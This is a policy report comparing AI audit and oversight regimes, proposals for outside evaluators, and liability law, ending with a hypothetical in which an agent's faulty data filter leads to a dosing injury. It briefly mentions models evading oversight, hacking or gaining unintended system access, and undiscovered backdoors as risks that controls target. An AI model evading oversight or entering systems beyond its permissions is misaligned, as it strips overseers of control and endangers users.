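| Standards body | Knows the method, but rarely has the staff or access | Brings many experts together, but often works slowly | Can help accredit auditors, but can't compel anyone | Has no control over the product |
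| Government | Can demand access by law, but has few specialists | Answers to voters, but lacks inside information | Can withdraw a licence, but may act for political reasons | Can compensate victims, but at taxpayers' expense |
| Court | Can order a company to hand over records, but only after a dispute begins | Can adapt a general duty of care to new cases, but unpredictably | Can question experts on both sides, but only about one case | Decides who pays, but may take years |

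The developer has to do most of the checking, because nobody else is there when an agent changes a filter. The case for letting it set the criteria too is weaker, because the public should have a say in how many leaked questions or dangerous answers are acceptable. The developer knows which tests are feasible, so it could propose the test and a public body could set the limit.

Courts can also set criteria after the event. In *The T.J. Hooper* (1932), a US appeal court held tugboat owners liable for barges lost in a storm because their tugs had no working radios to receive weather warnings. Few tug companies supplied radios at the time, but the court held that a whole industry can be too slow to adopt a precaution. A developer therefore cannot assume that it is safe from a negligence claim just because its rivals skip the same checks.

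The case of the French breast implant maker PIP shows what can happen when nobody oversees the certifier. PIP filled implants with cheap industrial silicone while a certification body, TÜV Rheinland, repeatedly approved its quality system. In 2017, the EU's Court of Justice ruled that such a body has no general duty to make surprise inspections or test products, although it must act on signs of trouble. A law that requires AI audits should therefore specify what the auditor must examine.

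Governments can force a company to give a checker access, but they are not always neutral. Gold (2026), in *White House to meet with top AI companies*, reports that the Pentagon labelled Anthropic a "supply chain risk" after a dispute over safety guardrails in models the military wanted to use. At the same time, the White House was working with Anthropic on the voluntary framework for testing models before release. In August, AI companies still didn't know which part of the administration would lead those reviews. A government that buys and tests models, and argues with their makers, should publish its criteria, but many of this framework's standards are classified.

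### What the EU requires

The EU AI Act places duties on a model's "provider", meaning whoever develops the model, or has it developed, and puts it on the market under their own name. A company is still the provider if its AI agents wrote all the code.

Providers of general-purpose models must keep technical documentation that covers how they obtained, selected and filtered the training data. They must also have a copyright policy, publish a summary of the training content and give information to companies that build on the model. If the model poses systemic risk, the provider must also test it (including with adversarial methods), assess and reduce the risks, protect the model against theft and report serious incidents to the Commission's AI Office.

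The Commission can demand documents, evaluate a model itself or appoint independent experts to do it. Companies that sign the code of practice also agree to use qualified outside evaluators for models with systemic risk. The two main exceptions are when the model is similar to one already shown to be safe, and when the company has searched for qualified evaluators and found none. Because of the second exception, a shortage of evaluators weakens the commitment.

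Someone who modifies another company's model can become a provider too. Commission guidelines from July 2025 generally set the threshold at one third of the computing used to train the original. If the original took 3 × 10²⁵ operations, a company that used more than 10²⁵ for further training would take on a provider's duties for its modification. Most fine-tuning uses far less, so a company could remove a model's safeguards without reaching the threshold. Under the rules for high-risk systems, anyone who makes a substantial modification to such a system, or changes a system's purpose so that it becomes high-risk, takes on the provider's duties however little computing the change requires.

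### What California, New York and Illinois require

California's SB 53 places its main duties on developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue that have trained a model using more than 10²⁶ operations. They must publish and follow a safety framework that explains how they assess catastrophic risks, including the risk that a model used internally evades oversight. They must also publish a report before each release and send the state's emergency services office summaries of their risk assessments for internal use, by default every three months. They must report a critical safety incident within 15 days, or within 24 hours if people are in imminent danger of death or serious injury.

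The developer chooses its own risk thresholds. *Trust but Verify* (Ziosi, 2026), a Carnegie Endowment report with Scott Singer as lead writer, describes a system in which companies design and disclose their practices and government bodies verify their claims. This system is still mostly an aim. California's SB 53 provides the state with reports and lets the attorney general sue, but it doesn't set up routine inspections. The Carnegie report concludes that the state will have to strengthen its evaluation capacity.

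Two California laws from 2026 deal with the auditors. AB 1405 creates a public register and, from January 2029, bans unregistered people from selling or conducting the audits it covers. According to the legislative digest in CalMatters' *AB 1405* (2026), auditors may not accept an audit if a financial, business or employment interest would reasonably be expected to impair their independence. They also may not seek a job with the company while auditing it. Anyone can report an auditor's misconduct to the state, which can remove the auditor from the register. The digest mentions fees and disclosures, but no examination of competence.

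The other law, SB 813, concerns independent verification organisations, private bodies that check whether developers meet specified requirements. *These three states laid the foundation for third-party audits*, by the Transparency Coalition, a campaign group that supports such audits, reports that a state agency will convene working groups to set standards and procedures for these bodies. Neither law appears to require developers to hire an auditor. Virginia has told a legislative commission to recommend a licensing system, which could lead to a bill in early 2027.

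New York's amended RAISE Act closely resembles SB 53, but it gives developers 72 hours to report an incident, and a new office in the Department of Financial Services oversees them.

Illinois's SB 315 goes further than the other two laws, though it uses largely the same definitions and thresholds, according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026). Illinois Senate GOP's *New law establishes AI safety and transparency standards* (2026) describes a 72-hour deadline for reporting critical safety incidents, shortened to 24 hours if there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury. From 2028, large developers must also undergo an annual audit by an independent third party. Latham & Watkins' *Illinois joins growing state level effort to regulate frontier AI* calls these compliance audits and says no other US law requires them.

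Cooley's *Illinois SB 315 signals next phase of AI regulation* (2026) describes this as a move from self-reporting to independent verification. The change is an improvement because an outsider can find that a company did not do what it promised in its framework. But if the framework doesn't mention data filters, the auditor may have nothing to compare them with. The bill summary in LegiScan's *IL SB0315* (2026) covers auditors' access and the publication of results but lists no register or licence for auditors. California's register may not open until a year after the first Illinois audits are due.

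### Australia's plan

The Australian plan of November 2026, which followed the breach of the Medicare statistics portal, would create a regulator specifically for frontier AI companies. Piper Alderman list six proposed duties:

1. keep security controls in place throughout development and deployment;
2. identify and manage serious risks;
3. allow independent evaluation;
4. notify the government of incidents rapidly;
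5. publish safety and security frameworks;
6. respond to new standards and rules as the technology changes.

The regulator would enforce these duties, with technical advice from the Australian AI Safety Institute. The institute could then work closely with developers without having to decide on penalties. The security duty also covers development, so it would apply to models that only a company's own staff use. But the government has not published a draft law or said which companies the rules would cover, what independent evaluation involves, or whether directors could face personal penalties.

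### The White House Accord

On 29 September 2026, President Trump and executives from Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. Crowell & Moring's *White House Announces AI Responsibility Accord* (2026) describes a one-page document with four layers of checks:

- internal controls to monitor models during training and deployment, and to stop them from hacking or gaining unintended access to systems;
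- an internal team that makes sure the controls work and fixes any problems;
- an independent external auditor or evaluator that assesses the controls;
- an independent committee of the board that receives reports from the internal team and the auditor.

This structure is sensible for a company because the people who run the controls are not the only ones who judge them. However, Business Standard's *US AI accord* notes that the Accord names no common auditor and no single testing method. The companies will meet regularly to agree on standards, so they will set the criteria for their own checks. The Accord is voluntary, though Trump called it "morally binding".

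AP's *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to ‘self-police’ AI development* reports that the companies were already taking some of the Accord's steps or had promised to. Shri Narayanan, an engineering professor at the University of Southern California, thought the Accord balanced regulation with room to innovate, including in safety. His colleague Robin Jia was sceptical of putting "so much faith in self-policing", given the recent hacking incidents. The Accord leaves open the option of making the steps law.

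At a meeting on 3 December, the companies agreed to some deadlines. CNA's *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday* (2026) quotes them from a White House statement:

| Deadline | Commitment |
|---|---|
| 31 December 2026 | Form an internal team and hire an external auditor to monitor model safety |
| 31 December 2026 | Announce a process for internal controls that monitor alignment and keep models out of systems they should not enter |
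| 31 January 2027 | Have minimum internal standards for those controls in place |
| 31 January 2027 | "Aim to" have an independent board committee meet to review compliance |

The companies have four weeks to choose an auditor, and the auditor may start work a month before the minimum standards exist. The statement, as quoted, sets no requirements for the auditor's access or qualifications and does not require companies to publish the findings. Anyone checking whether a company has kept its promise should ask for the audit contract, which would show what the auditor may see, who can end the engagement, and whether the results can become public.

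The next table compares the Accord with the laws and the Australian plan.

| | Does the checks | Sets the criteria | Checks the checker | Penalty for a breach |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, models with systemic risk | Provider | The Act in general terms; the code and the provider in detail | The Commission | Up to 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher |
| California SB 53 | Developer | Mostly the developer | Nobody routinely | Up to $1 million per violation |
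| New York RAISE Act | Developer | Mostly the developer | A state office, with limited powers | Up to $1 million, then $3 million for repeat violations |
| Illinois SB 315 | Developer | Mostly the developer | An outside auditor from 2028 | Civil penalties |
| Australian plan | Developer and independent evaluators | Government | A new regulator | "Significant penalties", not yet defined |
| White House Accord | Developer | The companies together | An auditor the company hires and a board committee | None |

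For a developer with $20 billion in turnover, the maximum EU fine would be $600 million, compared with $1 million for one violation in California. The California fine might cost less than a one-day release delay, so its effect would depend largely on bad publicity.

### Three proposals for outside checkers

Krywko reports that Amodei would embed outside evaluators at Anthropic, give them access comparable to that of the company's own risk teams, and let them publish their findings. Anthropic could redact security-sensitive, legally privileged or proprietary material, but not findings that were merely unfavourable. Altman promised that OpenAI would also embed outside evaluators.

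Chiodo, the Cambridge mathematician, thinks this reservation defeats the purpose. He also says auditors mainly need access to people, because an auditor with a million documents can do no more than one with none. But auditors who share an office and Friday drinks with those people find them harder to criticise, and the legal scholar Lilian Edwards calls the arrangement "an absolute recipe for cultural capture".

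Nuclear plant inspection offers a partial answer. The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission stations resident inspectors at each operating plant. They see the work every day, but the government employs them, and the commission limits how long they can stay at one site. AI companies could accept similar rotation, and an outside panel could decide disputes over redactions. Even with both measures, a developer could still end a voluntary arrangement.

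Demis Hassabis has proposed an industry-funded testing body modelled on FINRA, which regulates US securities brokers. Brokers that deal with the public generally have to join FINRA, which writes rules, inspects members and can fine or expel them. Members' fees fund it, but a government agency, the Securities and Exchange Commission, approves its rules and hears appeals. Companies would volunteer their models for testing by Hassabis's body. Without compulsory membership and a public supervisor, it would lack the two features that do most to stop brokers from ignoring or controlling FINRA.

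Gillian Hadfield and Jack Clark propose licensed private regulators in *Regulatory Markets* (2023). Their system works in four steps:

1. The government sets the outcome, such as a maximum rate of dangerous answers.
2. It licenses private regulators that show they can achieve this outcome.
3. Each developer has to buy oversight from a licensed regulator of its choice and follow that regulator's rules.
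4. The government monitors the results and withdraws licences from regulators that fail.

Private regulators would compete to find better and cheaper methods, and could pay specialists more than a government can. But developers might choose the most lenient regulator. Before the 2008 financial crisis, banks chose and paid the agencies that rated their mortgage securities, and the agencies gave top ratings to many securities that later failed. Hadfield and Clark rely on the government to notice such leniency by measuring outcomes. The government could measure the rate of dangerous answers in a random sample, but nobody can measure the number of undiscovered backdoors. Hadfield also co-wrote the proposal for comprehension audits, and Clark is a co-founder of Anthropic.

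| | Embedded evaluators | Hassabis's industry body | Licensed private regulators |
|---|---|---|---|
| Access | Close to an employee's, while the developer allows it | Models that companies volunteer, up to 30 days before release | Whatever the law and licence require |
| Independence | At risk from daily contact and redactions | At risk from the companies that fund it | At risk from developers shopping for leniency |
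| Funding | Could come from the developer, charities or government | AI companies | Fees from the developers they regulate |
| Expertise | Can learn one company's systems in depth | Can compare models across companies | Can specialise, if fees are high enough |
| Capacity | Needs a team at every company | One team can serve several companies | Can grow with demand, but rival regulators duplicate work |

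The proposals can be combined. For instance, a licensed private regulator could station its own staff inside a developer, where they would have a legal right to stay. Access during development matters most for AI-designed models, so embedded staff are a better choice than a body that sees a model only in the last 30 days before release.

### Choosing and paying the auditor

The best evidence on auditors' independence comes from pollution audits. *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors* (Esther Duflo and colleagues, 2013) describes a two-year experiment with industrial plants in the Indian state of Gujarat. Normally, each plant chose and paid its own auditor, and auditors often reported emissions just below the legal limit when the true figure was higher. For a random half of the plants, the researchers assigned auditors at random, paid them a fixed fee from a central fund, had other people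 repeat some of their measurements, and in the second year tied their pay to accuracy.

Auditors under the new system were about 80% less likely to falsely report that a plant met the limit, and the plants reduced their pollution. The experiment does not show which of the changes mattered most. Pollution is also easier to remeasure than the quality of AI research. Still, checking a data filter is reasonably similar to checking pollution, because a second tester can insert fresh questions and see whether the first auditor's result was accurate.

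Under the Accord, each company chooses its own auditor, as the Gujarat plants did before the experiment. Without waiting for a law, companies could copy the experiment by paying into a common fund that assigned auditors and repeated a sample of their tests. Industry funding would then be less of a problem, because no company could reward or dismiss its own auditor.

### How many auditors there are

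There is no reliable count of qualified frontier AI auditors. Krywko notes that no standard defines a rigorous audit, so nobody can say who is qualified to do one. California's register will eventually provide a count, but only of people who have registered.

Government testing bodies have few specialists, and Anthropic and OpenAI both turned to the same non-profit, METR, for outside reviews in 2026.

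Experts also move between AI developers and the organisations that check them. By the time *Trust but Verify* appeared, one of its writers had joined Anthropic and another had joined the California office that receives reports under SB 53. Dean Ball, one of its advisers, had moved to OpenAI. People who know both sides are useful, but an auditor who hopes to work for a developer has a reason to stay on good terms with it.

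A rough calculation gives an idea of the demand. Suppose six developers each need three kinds of outside check:

| Check | Assumption | Full-time people per developer |
|---|---|---|
| Annual compliance audit | $1 million, all spent on experts at $150 an hour | About 4 |
| Comprehension audits | 90 a quarter | About 8 |
| Embedded evaluators | One for each of eight main development roles | 8 |

That makes about 20 people per developer and 120 in total, roughly as many as the whole technical staff of Britain's AI Security Institute. The third row uses Chiodo's rule that an audit team needs a counterpart for every role in the development team, because it cannot audit a role that none of its own members understands. The number of roles is a guess. A developer could easily pay for 20 people, so the limit is likely to be a shortage of expertise rather than money.

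AB 1405 exempts licensed accountants from some of its requirements if they meet certain conditions. This could quickly increase the number of available auditors, since the United States has several hundred thousand accountants. They know how to sample records and question managers, but few could judge whether an agent's experiment supports its conclusion. They would be more useful on teams with engineers. An accountant could confirm that a developer had kept every failed test result, leaving the engineers free to examine the filter.

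### Liability when no person wrote the faulty part

Someone harmed by a model can usually seek compensation in two ways. In a negligence claim, the victim has to show that the developer owed them a duty of care, failed to take reasonable care, and caused the harm by that failure. In a product liability claim, the victim has to show that the product was defective and that the defect caused the harm, but often doesn't have to prove that anyone was careless.

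Negligence does not require a person to have written the faulty code. People decided to let an agent change the filter, to rely on an AI checker and to release the model, and a court can ask whether those decisions were reasonable. In *United States v. Carroll Towing* (1947), Judge Learned Hand expressed the idea as a comparison. Leaving out a precaution is negligent if

*B* < *P* × *L*,

where *B* is the cost of the precaution, *P* the probability of harm it would prevent and *L* the size of the loss. Suppose a planted-question test costs $20,000 and lowers the chance of a $50 million loss by 1 in 500. The expected saving is $100,000, so skipping the test looks negligent. Courts rarely have such exact numbers, but a developer's own records of missed faults could supply some of them.

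Companies have tried to blame their AI systems. In *Moffatt v. Air Canada* (2024), Air Canada's chatbot gave a passenger wrong information about a refund for bereavement travel. The airline suggested that the chatbot was a separate legal entity responsible for its own actions. The Canadian tribunal rejected this and ordered the airline to pay about C$800. Since January 2026, California's AB 316 has barred defendants who developed, modified or used an AI system from arguing that the system caused the harm autonomously. They can still dispute that the harm was foreseeable or that the system caused it.

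An AI system has no money to pay compensation and no legal duties, so blaming it would leave the victim with nobody to sue. Developers would also have an incentive to remove people from the work, since every human decision would add to their liability. However, holding companies responsible might make them pay for behaviour that nobody could have predicted. Negligence law deals with this by requiring only reasonable care, but a victim may then receive nothing if every human decision was reasonable and the model still caused harm.

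Product liability can fill the gap. In the United States, it is still unclear whether software counts as a product, although in 2025 a federal judge in Florida let product liability claims over a chatbot app go ahead in *Garcia v. Character Technologies*. The EU's revised Product Liability Directive, by contrast, states that software, including AI, is a product. Member states must put the directive into national law by 9 December 2026, and it covers products placed on the market after that date. A manufacturer is liable without fault if a defect kills or injures someone, damages private property or destroys private data, but businesses cannot claim under the directive.

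The directive also helps victims when the developer holds the evidence. Once a victim presents a plausible case, a court can order the developer to disclose its evidence. If the developer refuses, the court presumes that the product was defective. The court can also presume that the product was defective, or that the defect caused the harm, if the technology makes proof excessively difficult and the victim shows that the claim is likely to be true.

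In most member states a company can escape liability by showing that no one could have discovered the defect with the scientific knowledge of the time. Showing that its own engineers did not know about it isn't enough. If an established test would have found the defect, the defence should fail, even if the developer's AI checker had approved the work.

Causation can be difficult under negligence. Suppose the model gave a dangerous answer to one question in 10,000 before the faulty change and three in 10,000 after it. The chance that the change was responsible for any particular dangerous answer is

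(3 − 1) / 3 = 67%.

This is enough in a civil case, where the victim normally has to show that something is more likely than not. If the earlier rate was two in 10,000, the chance is only 33%, and a claim based on the filter would probably fail. A product liability claim can avoid this problem, because the victim only has to show that the finished product was defective, not which change made it defective.

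### A worked case

Suppose that in 2028 a large developer asks an agent to speed up a filter meant to remove unreliable medical pages from its training data. The agent's version no longer reads text inside tables, so pages with wrong drug doses get through. An AI checker approves the change because the filter is faster and passes all the old tests. No person reviews the change. The developer trains a model on the filtered data and releases it. A parent follows the model's advice to give a child ten times the correct dose of a painkiller, and the child spends a week in hospital.

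The table assumes that the model and developer exceed the size thresholds in all three places and, for the EU, that the model poses systemic risk.

| Check | EU | California | Illinois |
|---|---|---|---|
| Review the changed filter before training | Nobody | Nobody, unless the developer's framework promises it | Nobody, unless the framework promises it |
| Test the AI checker before relying on it | Nobody | Nobody, unless the framework promises it | Nobody, unless the framework promises it |
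| Document how the data were filtered | Developer | Developer, but only in a general public summary under another law, AB 2013 | Nobody, under SB 315 |
| Test the finished model | Developer, for systemic risks | Developer, for catastrophic risks | Developer, for catastrophic risks |
| Test for wrong doses | Probably nobody | Nobody | Nobody |
| Have an outsider check the developer's compliance | Nobody routinely; the Commission may investigate, and the code calls for outside evaluators | Nobody | Independent auditor, every year |
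| Report the child's injury to the authorities | Developer, if it counts as serious harm to health | Probably nobody | Probably nobody |

The state laws target disasters. SB 53, for example, defines a catastrophic risk in terms of more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or over $1 billion in damage, from a single incident of certain kinds. A model that poisoned people one at a time would not easily fit that definition. The Illinois auditor might examine the company thoroughly and truthfully report that it had followed its framework, even if its model had caused such harm.

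Nobody in any of the three places had a specific duty to make the two checks that would probably have stopped the fault. A legislature could add these duties without prescribing a technology, by requiring a named person to be accountable for each change to training data and requiring evidence of an AI checker's catch rate before a company uses it in place of human review. If the developer had sold the model as part of a medical device in the EU, the rules for high-risk systems would have required it to manage the quality of its training data. But these rules will not apply to such devices until August 2028, and a general chatbot may never fall under them.

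The child's family could still sue. In California, the developer could not blame the agent. It could argue that relying on the AI checker was reasonable, and that argument would be stronger if it had tested the checker with planted faults, including some inside tables, and the checker had done well. The family might then lose a negligence claim. Illinois courts would ask much the same question about reasonable care. SB 315 would not help the family directly, because it gives private people no right to sue.

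In the EU, the developer's care would matter less, but the developer could argue that a wrong dose is merely information, which the revised directive says is not a product. It could also cite the *Krone* case of 2021, in which a newspaper had told readers to leave grated horseradish on their skin for hours instead of minutes, and a reader was injured. The EU's Court of Justice ruled that the inaccurate advice did not make the newspaper a defective product. The family would reply that the software produced the dose for this particular child and is defective if it does so unsafely. The family's argument seems stronger, but no court has settled the point under the revised directive.

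The auditor would probably pay nothing. Courts in the United States and Britain have long restricted claims against auditors by people who did not hire them, partly because one careless report could otherwise expose a small firm to unlimited claims. But if another company had built a medicine app on the model, an EU court could hold that company liable alongside the developer. The family could then claim the full amount from either company, and the two would have to divide the cost between themselves.
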